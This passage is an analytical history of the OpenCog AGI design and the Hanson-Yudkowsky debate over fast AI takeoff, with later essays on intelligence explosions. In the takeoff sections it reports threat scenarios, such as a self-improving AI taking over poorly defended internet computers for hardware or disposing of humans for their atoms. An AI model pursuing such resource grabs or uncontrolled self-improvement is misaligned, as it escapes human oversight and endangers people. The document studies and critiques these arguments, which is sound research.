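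MOSES also has a search problem, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. The statistical model helps only if good programs share features that it can represent.

### Choosing what to think about and what to do

ECAN works like a small economy inside the Atomspace. Each Atom holds two artificial currencies: short-term importance, which determines how much processing time the Atom gets, and long-term importance, which determines whether it stays in memory. An Atom that helps to achieve a goal receives more currency and passes some of it to associated Atoms. When a robot thinks about a tower, for example, its memories of other towers and of people who have seen them also become more important. By itself, ECAN is simple and needs fairly little computation. Goertzel expected it to narrow the searches of PLN and MOSES.

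The programmers give the system a few permanent goals, such as pleasing its teacher, learning new things and protecting its body. To decide how to act, it uses statements of this form:

context + procedure → goal

Each statement has a truth value. For example, a virtual dog might store the statement that if a friendly person is nearby (context) and the dog begs (procedure), then it will probably get food (goal). If one part is missing, the system can try to fill it in. MOSES can search for a procedure that achieves a given goal in a given context, and PLN can search for a context in which a known procedure is likely to work, such as a place where begging will succeed. The system then carries out the procedure with the highest expected benefit to its goals in the current situation.

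### What cognitive synergy means

The searches in both PLN and MOSES quickly become too large. Goertzel's solution was cognitive synergy, in which a stuck method converts part of its problem into a form that another method can work on.

In Goertzel's example, a robot at a preschool has to predict whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN tries the obvious inferences and reaches no confident conclusion. It then gives MOSES lists of people who did and didn't become regular visitors, and MOSES searches for a program that tells the two groups apart. It might find that older men who wear ties rarely come back. Bob is wearing a tuxedo, so the rule doesn't quite fit him, but PLN can infer that a tuxedo is similar formal dress and conclude that he probably won't come back.

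*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) gives a mathematical definition of being stuck, and defines synergy as a relationship in which processes help each other when that happens. In simple terms, synergy requires that:

cost of continuing with method 1 > cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it with method 2 + cost of translating the answer back

This can fail because translating between kinds of memory sometimes takes a lot of computation, as Goertzel acknowledged, or because method 2 may be just as stuck as method 1. The help also has to be considerable. In the earlier PLN example, if another method ruled out half of the 20 options at each step, there would still be ten billion routes. If it left only two options at each step, there would be about a thousand. So the other methods have to give good advice at almost every step, without using much computation.

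Goertzel's longest example follows a single request through nearly all of CogPrime. A teacher asks a robot to use blocks to build something the teacher hasn't seen before.

1. The robot interprets the sentence, and its goal of pleasing the teacher becomes active. That goal passes importance to a new subgoal, which is to build something new that the teacher will like.
2. ECAN spreads importance to Atoms about blocks, past buildings and the teacher's tastes.
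3. The robot has learned that new concepts often surprise people, so it spends more time combining old ones. One combination is "car-man".
4. MOSES, or a simpler search, finds a procedure for building an arm for the car-man.
5. PLN predicts how the structure will behave, for instance that something tall and thin may fall over. The simulator lets the robot try out parts of the plan before it touches the real blocks.
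6. After a few false starts, the robot builds the car-man. The teacher calls it beautiful, and the Atoms and procedures that contributed gain importance, so the robot is more likely to use them again.

This was a thought experiment about what a finished CogPrime might do. Goertzel noted that a specialised program could do the same task much more easily. He wanted a system that could do it with general methods, which it could also use for other tasks.

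### The evidence for synergy

The whole design depends on cognitive synergy. Goertzel called it "absolutely critical" and expected that without it, each separate method would be overwhelmed by its own search. In the same overview, he wrote that his reasons for expecting synergy were essentially qualitative. He had no theorems about it and had observed it only in simple cases.

The project's other papers add little to this. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) presented synergy as a hypothesis. The 2017 formal model left the detailed application to OpenCog for a future paper. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Potapov, Belikov and colleagues, 2019) mentions the joint use of PLN and evolutionary methods as an example of synergy, but its experiments don't measure how much such combinations help.

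Goertzel's explanation for the lack of evidence was that the methods would produce general intelligence only when nearly all of them were working together, so testing individual parts would reveal little about the whole. He also doubted that anyone could devise a rigorous test of partial progress towards AGI that would convince sceptics and be impossible for specialised programs to pass.

This may be true of the whole mind, but the claim about PLN and MOSES is easier to test. Researchers could give the same problems to PLN alone, to MOSES alone and to the two together, with the same total computing time in each case. If the combination solved clearly more problems, there would be synergy between at least these two parts. A negative result wouldn't prove that the complete system would fail, but it would be evidence against the mechanism that is supposed to make it work. The all-or-nothing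 view also made OpenCog risky, because its developers might have had to finish almost everything before they found out whether the basic idea was right.

### What OpenCog could change about itself

OpenCog could change a lot of what it knew, and some of how it used that knowledge:

- **Knowledge.** It could add and remove Atoms and revise their truth values and importance.
- **Skills.** MOSES could write new programs for particular tasks.
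- **Habits of reasoning.** The system could store records of earlier inferences, look for patterns in them and use these to guide later ones.
- **Concepts about itself.** The design includes a process that finds groups of Atoms which are often active together and turns each group into a new Atom, which the system can then reason about.

Programmers wrote OpenCog's core algorithms, PLN, MOSES and ECAN, and only programmers could replace them with something better. Potapov and colleagues explain that OpenCog stored PLN's inference rules as Atoms, so the system could inspect them and might in principle learn new ones. But the formulas that calculated the truth values were ordinary functions that people had written in languages such as Scheme and Python. OpenCog's rule engine could run these functions, but could not inspect them, change them or create new ones. So the system might have learned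 that its deductions about toy boxes were often wrong, but it couldn't have used its own reasoning to fix the deduction formula.

Potapov and colleagues tried to make PLN more adjustable by connecting it to PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks. They gave OpenCog examples of apples and bananas of different colours and had it infer the colour of each fruit. The training method corrected the system whenever a conclusion was wrong, and the system learned the right probability that an apple is green. This was a very easy test, since counting the green apples gives the same answer.

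They also replaced PLN's formula for one basic rule with a more flexible one that had four adjustable numbers, and training produced a good approximation of the original. However, when the system had to learn the formula and the probabilities at the same time, its answers could be right even though the probabilities no longer had a clear meaning. People still chose the rule, the general shape of the formula and the training method.

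In principle, better habits of reasoning could help OpenCog find even better ones, creating a small feedback loop. But the gains would be limited to what PLN could do with its existing rules and formulas. A hard takeoff would require the system to improve the methods themselves or invent better ones. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes designing a framework like OpenCog as work that people do "by hand", because no automated tool can manage that complexity.

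Goertzel expected this to change once OpenCog reached human level. It could then use automated theorem-proving to design new algorithms, and supercompilation to replace its procedures with faster ones that do the same thing. Supercompilation alone would probably not produce a takeoff, because it makes existing methods faster without finding better ones. How quickly the other improvements might happen was debated separately between 2010 and 2015.

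### The plan for an AGI toddler

Goertzel's team planned to work up to an adult mind by teaching a childlike one. They would complete the basic components, use them to control a virtual character or robot with roughly the abilities of a small child, and then teach it in a virtual or physical preschool with blocks, balls, teachers and other children.

The team chose a preschool for two main reasons. A preschool requires many abilities at once, including sight, movement, language, planning and social understanding. Psychologists also know a great deal about how children develop, so the team could compare the system's progress with a child's. Goertzel listed 14 areas of ability, each with example tasks. In one task, the robot has to use a stick to get a ball out of a corner. In another, a man called Ben puts a red ball in a red box while another man, Cassio, is in the room. Cassio then leaves,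 and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The robot has to predict where Cassio will look for it.

Goertzel suggested that good results in a quarter of the areas would be "interesting AGI progress", and that a system that did well in 90% of them would be almost at human level. He acknowledged that this measure was not rigorous. He also argued that a child-level CogPrime would not be far from adult level because it would already have all the basic parts, though he expected the rest to take a lot of work. That is plausible if the parts keep working as knowledge grows. But PLN and MOSES must both search more possibilities as problems get bigger, so success with a few blocks would be weak evidence of success with university mathematics.

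Goertzel forecast human-level AGI within about ten years, given enough effort. An OpenCog roadmap set out a path to "advanced human-level AGI" between 2011 and 2023. It described the dates as uncertain, partly because the money came from several sources with different goals.

### The record up to 2020

The best-documented early application was a group of virtual dogs in 2007 and 2008. According to Goertzel, they learned new behaviour by imitation and reward, explored their world, remembered their experiences and responded to commands and questions in English. He didn't consider them as intelligent as real dogs. *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing* (Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, 2010) described a virtual character that could have simple conversations about its surroundings and used what it perceived to work out what words such as "it"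 referred to.

In 2012, the team was working on characters in a world like the computer game Minecraft. A character would watch another build steps to reach something high up. It would then have to realise that steps could help in a different situation, and that a ladder or a tall friend might work if it had nothing to build steps with. This would have been a good test of general learning, but the overview describes these abilities as goals, not results.

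Using OpenCog with robots was harder. In 2009 and 2010, the team connected OpenCog to Nao, a small humanoid robot, through a separate system for perception and movement. Goertzel called the connection extremely simplistic. He doubted that OpenCog's general methods could process large amounts of raw sensor data in real time, and thought robots would need a deep-learning system that worked closely with the rest of CogPrime.

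From 2013, OpenCog provided software, including a model of emotions and drives, to Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Sophia. In the Loving AI project, Sophia led people through meditation exercises. Sophia made the work famous, but a robot can hold a convincing conversation with prepared dialogue, so Sophia's public appearances are poor evidence of how well OpenCog could reason or learn.

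The separate components had more practical uses. Researchers combined PLN with language software to suggest biological hypotheses from the abstracts of medical papers, and used MOSES to analyse biological data. Goertzel also mentioned unpublished commercial work with MOSES in finance, genetics and marketing. By 2017, more than fifty companies reportedly used OpenCog, including Huawei and Cisco. These uses suggest that parts of the software were valuable, but each was specialised, and a company could use MOSES without the rest of CogPrime.

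There are few numbers for judging the progress of the whole system. The 2012 overview gives no test scores for the dogs, the robots or the 14 areas of ability. Potapov and colleagues tested small parts of PLN on problems with known answers. Neither source compares a complete OpenCog system with other AI systems on a shared test.

### Why it fell short

By 2020, OpenCog had not produced an AGI with the abilities of a toddler, and some of its developers wanted to rebuild the software almost from scratch. There are two main explanations.

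Sceptics can argue that the approach itself was at fault. The design depended on the combined methods doing much more than the separate ones, but after more than a decade nobody had shown that they could. Goertzel and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenCog ran into limits in scale and ease of use. When developers connected it to a deep-learning library, it was considerably slower than modern neural network software, especially on graphics processors, the chips that usually run neural networks.

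The team's main reply was that it never had enough people or computing power to test the design properly. Goertzel estimated that refining, building and testing a system like CogPrime would take at least dozens of person-years of expert work. He thought a medium-sized team could do this in a number of years, for a fraction of what society spends on other kinds of science. The actual project was small and scattered. The 2011 paper on synergy, for example, had eight authors from a company and two universities. Its funders included the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Hanson Robotics and the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation, and Google paid students to contribute over two summers. In 2017, OpenCog became a founding member of SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that Goertzel had helped to start. Many of these supporters wanted particular applications, so some of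 the work did little to complete CogPrime.

The team's shortage of resources is a good explanation for why they didn't finish, but a less convincing one for the missing evidence of synergy, since a small team could have run a comparison of PLN and MOSES on modest hardware. More computing power would also help much less if the searches grow exponentially. In the example with 20 options per step, a thousand times as much computing power would allow only two or three more steps of reasoning. Scale could solve the problem only if the methods kept one another's searches under control, which the team had not shown they could do.

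In the early 1990s, Goertzel couldn't tell whether his programs were too small or fundamentally flawed. OpenCog's record up to 2020 leaves the same question partly open. The developers next turned to Hyperon, a redesign meant to run faster, scale more easily, and let the system rewrite much more of its own code.

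## 2008 to 2013: Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one better design could race ahead

OpenCog's small team hoped that a design combining the right methods would be enough to produce a mind. In 2008, the year OpenCog was released, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether one better design could let a single AI project overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with a live debate from 2011.

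Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought AI would bring extremely fast growth. Yudkowsky expected the growth to be local, with a single AI improving itself over weeks or hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else. Hanson expected many AIs and companies to improve together by trading with one another and copying one another's work.

They also disagreed about whether a mind's power comes mainly from its architecture or from its "content", the knowledge and skills it has accumulated. If a few insights about architecture provide most of that power, a small team might find the last one and suddenly pull ahead. No single discovery could do the same if the power comes mostly from a great mass of content, because the content would still have to be collected.

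### Feeding improvements back into the improver

An AI that writes a chess program is no better at programming afterwards. But if it writes a better method for storing and retrieving memories, and it relies on such a method itself, it can install the new version in its own code and start the next task more capable.

As in his work on seed AI, Yudkowsky contrasted human progress with that of an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. Human knowledge grows while the brains that produce it stay about the same, but such an AI would use its inventions to redesign itself.

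Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $300 after 30 years, but one who keeps buying more bonds with it has gained about $1,645. In the first case, the total return y grows in proportion to time: y = m × t. In the second, it grows at a rate proportional to itself: dy/dt = m × y, which gives exponential growth. He used this to show why past trends, in which gains didn't feed back into growth this way, might be a poor guide to self-improving AI, though he didn't think an equation this simple could describe such an AI.

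The loop can also fail because the program runs out of improvements, as Eurisko did and as a program that only speeds up its own code does. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky wrote that most AIs would not take off. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off rapidly, because a gradual takeoff would need a rate of diminishing returns within a narrow range, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

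A gradual takeoff is possible under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky suggested. A reader of *Hard Takeoff*, another of his posts in the debate, pointed out that m in the equation can have any value, and that no particular value separates slow growth from fast. The simple growth model supports this objection. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take between two and ten years for every value of r of 1 or more. Yudkowsky's argument is a fair reason to expect that self-improvement will either slow down or speed up, but it doesn't show that a takeoff would last only weeks.

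Yudkowsky needed separate reasons to expect a fast start, and one was a sudden gain in hardware. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make the improvements it had already identified. It could then take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, those improvements would take five years, and the extra hardware would help with every later improvement too. However, this works only for a design that can make good use of more hardware.

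### What the comparison with chimpanzees is meant to show

Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex is six times as large as expected. Yet of the two species, only humans can do science.

This suggests that fairly modest changes to a mind's design can greatly increase what it can do. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that human brains went through a series of improvements, each leading to the next. An AI might likewise seem unimpressive until a few final changes made it much more capable. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two species have been separate long enough to develop many complex differences.

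He also used the comparison to argue against diminishing returns. Evolution can't plan and only makes small random changes, keeping those that help. Even so, it seems to have produced better and better brains at a steady or rising pace. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Yudkowsky thought it would be strange if an intelligent designer, which understands what it is changing, stalled just above human level when evolution had not stalled below it.

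The weakness of this argument is that it treats human achievements as a measure of human brains. A person who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't invent calculus. Much of the gap between the two species may come from content, in the form of knowledge accumulated over thousands of years.

### Hanson's case for content

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that human architecture could develop content that other animals' could not, which let humans overtake animals that had existed for millions of years longer. Hanson argued for the importance of content itself, using a thought experiment in which a group of people with better-designed brains lived in a forest, isolated from everyone else. He expected ordinary humans, with all of civilisation's knowledge, to outcompete them. The blogger 1a3orn quotes both arguments in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of how well the two men's predictions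 had held up.

Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. If a head start in self-improving tools could let any small group race ahead, Engelbart's team was a good candidate. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a better mouse helps an engineer but doesn't improve the engineer's brain.

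Hanson also compared minds to cities. A good city depends on getting many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce one that is suddenly worth far more than all the others. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that gradual changes work better than a complete redesign.

Hanson's example from AI was Cyc. After creating Eurisko, Lenat decided that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he started the Cyc project in 1984 to enter millions of facts and rules of common sense by hand, and predicted that Cyc would then be able to learn by reading and run its own experiments. Hanson noted that Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but ignored the lesson Lenat drew from it, that architecture is overrated. Hanson added that if Lenat was right, a takeoff caused by better architecture was less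 plausible.

Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing all the English names in an AI with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well. Cyc would be left with a web of meaningless symbols, apart from some simple mathematics. He also said that Cyc couldn't reason with probabilities, make decisions, sense or act, among other things. Hanson replied that if someone replaced every word you heard with a random one, you couldn't hold a conversation either, so this was a bad test of the knowledge that conversation needs.

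### Whether rivals could copy a better design

Even a very good design gives its owner a lasting lead only if others can't copy it quickly. Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the lead in a technological race. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks and competitors share standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but expected leads to grow in AI.

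His reason was that AI designs differed so much. He couldn't imagine any two of the systems that researchers presented at AGI conferences exchanging knowledge directly. Even two AIs with the same design might form different internal concepts after seeing their first apple. Moving the concept from one to the other would then be like translating between languages.

Hanson thought this variety was a sign that the field was young. New technologies usually start with many incompatible designs, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a few that work. Once AI settled in the same way, a discovery in one system would soon help the others.

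### What each view predicts for a project like OpenCog

Yudkowsky thought a small team could produce a hard takeoff if it had the right insights. If so, OpenCog's lack of staff would matter less than whether cognitive synergy was one of those insights. But a design that just missed the threshold might achieve very little. Yudkowsky wrote that when researchers worked on their AGI designs, what happened was "mainly nothing".

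On Hanson's view, OpenCog would need far more knowledge and many more contributors. It might still succeed as a shared platform that many people added parts to over the years. But its code is open source, so rivals could copy whatever worked, and its success would be unlikely to let one project race ahead.

OpenCog's slow progress doesn't show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right, because both views can explain it. Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc applies only partly to OpenCog, which had probabilistic reasoning, a way of choosing actions and some ability to sense its surroundings. If someone replaced the names in the memory of a virtual dog controlled by OpenCog with random symbols, the dog could still beg for food, because its records were connected to things it saw and did. A fact that a programmer typed in would have no such connection.

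### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the problem in economic terms. When an AI spends its thinking ability on improving itself, how much more thinking ability does it get back? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He described three cases:

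- **k below 1.** Each improvement leads to less than its own worth of further improvement, and progress fizzles out. This could happen if every small gain in ability required an exponential increase in computing power.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI improves much as the world economy does, at a steady exponential rate, with no single system responsible for more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
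- **k far above 1, with quick reinvestment.** One AI rewrites its software, obtains more computers and becomes superintelligent before others can catch up.

Quick reinvestment can matter as much as a high k. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI can reinvest faster by rewriting code than by building a chip factory. Yudkowsky pointed out that a gain of 0.1% an hour is much better than a hundredfold gain each year. The hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year.

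He then looked for evidence about how large the returns might be.

**Brain size.** Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of human ancestors' brains that better mental algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and further thinking were of little use, evolution would shrink the brain to save energy. Instead, brains grew, and human brains are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. By analogy, better AI software might make extra hardware more valuable, and vice versa. But Yudkowsky accepted that this reveals little about the size of the effect. He also thought that selection pressures had probably increased during human evolution. This weakens his earlier argument from steady progress, because increasing pressure could have kept progress steady despite diminishing returns.

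Yudkowsky considered the objection that language gave humans a gain that can't be repeated. Once people could speak, knowledge built up from one generation to the next, and this may account for most of their advantage over chimpanzees. If so, a better brain would add much less than language did. He replied that humans are probably nowhere near the limit of how well knowledge can be shared. People need years to teach a skill, while an AI might copy it in full to a thousand others. This is a good reason to expect further gains from sharing knowledge, but it doesn't show that they would be as large as the gains from language.

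A neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so anything a brain does in one second takes at most about 100 steps in a row. A processor can do billions. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected better algorithms to matter more than speed, partly because a fast thinker may have to wait for experiments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly spend longer waiting for telescopes. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their work is limited by researchers rather than equipment. Modern AI research looks more like astronomy in this respect, because its experiments run on expensive chips that companies try to keep busy day and night.

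**Population.** In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from young chess stars. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine badly, since the players couldn't pass their thoughts or skills to one another directly. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the other side's online discussions, and said that this weakened the evidence substantially. He also argued that science had not sped up much even though there were far more scientists. He put this down mainly to human bureaucracy and poor communication, which AIs might avoid. But he accepted another possible explanation, that scientific problems get harder as the easy ones run out, which would slow AIs down too.

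The evidence about brains, speed and population suggests that large improvements are possible, but it doesn't give a value for k, and Yudkowsky didn't claim it did. He could not say whether the climb to superintelligence would take seconds, days, months or years, or how capable an AI must be for it to begin. He leaned towards a local takeoff mainly because he expected the returns to be large, so that conclusion also depends on the unknown value of k. He presented the question as an open problem. The philosopher Toby Ord took it up again in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

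### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Lenat (1995) was very hopeful that it would make progress in language and learning within ten years. Liu estimated in *Cyc* that the project eventually reached 30 million rules and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but found no evidence of general intelligence. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little information, or have it in the wrong form.

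Hanson's broader claim about content held up much better. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and the models would be of little use without it. But Hanson was wrong about how AI systems would acquire this knowledge. General learning methods extracted it from ordinary text, so nobody had to enter it rule by rule.

Language models also cast doubt on Yudkowsky's test with random symbols. A model receives text as numbered tokens, which are words or parts of words. If its developers shuffled the numbers before training, it would learn just as well, because it learns from the patterns in which the tokens occur. It couldn't talk to anyone who used the old numbers, which was Hanson's objection. Symbols with no link to the physical world can therefore carry a great deal of useful knowledge, given enough of them and a good learning method, both of which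 Cyc lacked.

Yudkowsky was far off about computing power. In 2008 he suspected that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of the time, perhaps even one from 1996. 1a3orn points out that the computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and that most of the progress depended on it. Better algorithms still mattered, and 1a3orn thought that by 2023 algorithms and data were probably holding back the richest companies more than chips were. But nobody had got far with a clever algorithm and very little hardware.

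Hanson was also right that designs would converge. Most leading systems came to use one type of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement for text could often help with images or speech. Developers can combine two versions of the same image generator by averaging their weights, without the translation problem that Yudkowsky expected.

Other evidence is more mixed. In 2017 the Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw this as proof that a good architecture can quickly replace centuries of human knowledge. Hanson called it weak evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to make fast progress without much content. Go also differs from most real problems because it has exact rules and a program can play itself any number of times. Yudkowsky also argued that language models supported him because a fairly simple design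 had learned to do many different things. 1a3orn agreed that it had, but couldn't find a clear prediction of this in the debate.

It is also unclear whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated existing AI from human-level AI. The transformer might count as one of them. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements, which seems closer to Hanson's account.

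Up to 2023, a better design alone had not let a small team overtake competitors with far more data and computing power, which was discouraging for OpenCog. An integrative architecture could still make this possible if it needed much less of both, or if it could use what other systems had already learned.

None of this settles whether an AI could race ahead by improving itself. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to start only when an AI understood the field well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook. Hanson's successful predictions were about systems that people were improving, and no AI of that period could have done that work itself.

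## 2010 to 2015: OpenCog's designers on how fast their system would improve

Unlike Hanson and Yudkowsky, who argued about takeoff in general, Goertzel was defending his own design, OpenCog. Some readers of his blog thought it would kill everyone if it worked, and after he posted about it in 2010, a number of them wrote that they hoped the project would fail. Over the next five years, he explained in several essays how fast he expected a system like his to improve and why he thought it was reasonable to build one.

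### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel replied to these readers in an October 2010 blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. He had worked with the Singularity Institute and had held the title of director of research there, but he disagreed with a view he often heard from its staff and supporters. This view, which he called the Scary Idea, was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction.

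He couldn't find a written argument for this, so he pieced one together from conversations and online discussions. It has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift towards values that have little to do with ours.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
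4. If the AGI isn't provably safe when the takeoff starts, it will very probably end up with no respect for humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but doubted the second, because human values have changed a great deal over history and seemed to him fairly robust. He had no strong opinion about the fourth, since he thought the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early systems.

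On the third premise, he accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely until an AGI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be somewhat gradual. If he was right on both counts, a system like OpenCog would spend a long time visibly intelligent but unable to take off, which would give developers plenty of warning. He therefore wanted to start with artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. People could then decide, knowing much more, whether to build an AI capable of a hard takeoff.

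This plan's weak point is its comparison with a child. A human toddler can't program, but a toddler-level AGI might have a very different mix of abilities. OpenCog's design included MOSES, which writes small programs, and the system would have a computer's speed and memory. It might fail to predict where Cassio will look for the ball and still be better than most adults at improving code. Judging by Eurisko's failure, it would need far more than that to take off, so Goertzel may well have been right about OpenCog. But the warning would have to come from tests of the system's ability to design AI, which his preschool tasks didn't measure.

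Many replies in a LessWrong thread, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), dealt with the fourth premise. One reader argued that a very intelligent AGI would need empathy, because it could gain more from cooperating with people indefinitely than from getting rid of them. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, since nobody can do everything at once. Others answered that this principle assumes you can't turn your trading partner into something more useful, whereas an AGI could use the atoms in human bodies to build more of itself. They added that an AGI might lose more by waiting for slow human replies than it gained from the trade.

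Another reader found the idea frightening even without a takeoff. The reader argued that companies, parties and governments already pursue the wrong goals and people can't stop them, although none of these organizations is as intelligent as a well-educated person. If the comparison with AI holds, people could lose control during the gradual stage that Goertzel was counting on.

### An AGI that turns up for work

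*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), an essay by Richard Loosemore and Goertzel, makes a fuller argument about self-improvement. It gives one absolute prerequisite for an explosion, which is that the AGI must be intelligent enough to understand its own design. An AGI that could only work as a general household servant wouldn't qualify. The explosion begins when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". Until then, progress can be only as fast as human researchers can think.

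The essay considered a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence (100H to 1,000H). Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledged that nobody could precisely measure general intelligence beyond the human level, so they relied mainly on examples about the speed of research. If the whole gain were in speed, a 1,000H system could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, which would give it about 2.7 years of thinking time. They set no deadline, and said that even a century-long climb would be an explosion "of sorts". They were therefore defending Good's argument, and a hard takeoff was only one of the outcomes they allowed for.

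They also assumed that somebody had already built the human-level AGI. They wrote that some AI researchers might expect an explosion because those researchers think they know how to build such an AGI, but they left out their own designs to keep the argument uncontroversial. The essay doesn't rely on the Atomspace, PLN or cognitive synergy, so even if its argument is sound, it gives no reason to think that OpenCog would ever become intelligent enough for the argument to apply.

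### Sandberg's bottlenecks

Anders Sandberg, a futurist, had been to a workshop on intelligence explosions and was struck by how confident some people were about the speed of self-improvement. In January 2011, he posted seven possible bottlenecks to an email list and asked which would matter most. Loosemore and Goertzel replied to all seven, and to an eighth that they added.

The first two were economic growth and the availability of investment. Loosemore and Goertzel expected heavy investment once a human-level AGI existed, whatever the state of the economy. They thought governments would race one another as they had in the Apollo era, and that the AGI would be immediately useful in software and finance. This argument is convincing only for the period after human-level AGI. They admitted that AGI research was short of money in 2011, and said only that they didn't expect the shortage to last.

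Sandberg's third bottleneck was the time it takes to run experiments. If 10% of a research project's time goes on experiments that nothing can speed up, an AGI that thinks a thousand times faster will finish the project only about ten times sooner. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that a more intelligent scientist may find a quicker experiment. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AGI might get the same information from a clever test on a tiny scale. They also observed that companies complain about the cost and shortage of researchers, not about the slowness of nature, and argued that it would be an odd coincidence if science had reached both limits at once. These complaints are good evidence that more researchers would speed up science today, but much weaker evidence about a world with a thousand times as much thinking, where researchers are no longer scarce and experiments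 are the main remaining delay.

Hardware would determine how many copies of the AGI could run. Loosemore and Goertzel thought copying would be one of the most important causes of an intelligence explosion, because a single expert AGI could become a whole community of experts. If each copy needed a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of these machines with a massive effort, but not a million in a couple of years. The explosion would then start slowly and speed up as hardware became cheaper.

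Limited bandwidth could slow communication between AGIs or within one. Loosemore and Goertzel thought research could be divided into enough separate problems that AGIs would rarely have to wait for one another. They took the internal limit more seriously. If every item in an AGI's working memory had to connect to every other, 1,000 items would need about 500,000 connections and 2,000 items would need about two million. So it might be hard to make the AGI think about more things at once, but it could still think faster.

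They expected plenty of room for this because neurons are slow. If the electronic parts of a brain-like AGI worked at the pace of neurons, they would exchange signals about once a millisecond, in which time light travels 300 kilometres. If they ran a thousand times faster, light would still travel 300 metres between signals, so the speed of light, another item on Sandberg's list, wouldn't be much of a problem either. But OpenCog's methods already ran on processors that perform billions of steps a second. If OpenCog needed all that speed to reach human level, it would already have used up electronics' speed advantage over neurons.

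They added one bottleneck, the possibility that human-level intelligence needs quantum computing. They saw no evidence for this, and thought that even if it were true, it would only delay the intelligence explosion until engineers built suitable computers.

The remaining item, software complexity, has the most to do with architecture. An AGI might understand its own software and still find it too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel answered mainly that it could develop faster hardware instead, since a thousandfold increase in clock speed would be enough for an intelligence explosion. They also thought an AGI would probably be better than people at improving software, because it could connect directly to programming tools and to systems that check code for errors, but they said their case didn't depend on this.

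Their fallback argument doesn't help show which architectures could take off, because it applies to any human-level AGI that could run on a faster chip. Faster chips are also hard to make. The clock speeds of ordinary processors levelled off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers were adding cores instead, which speed up only work that can be split between them.

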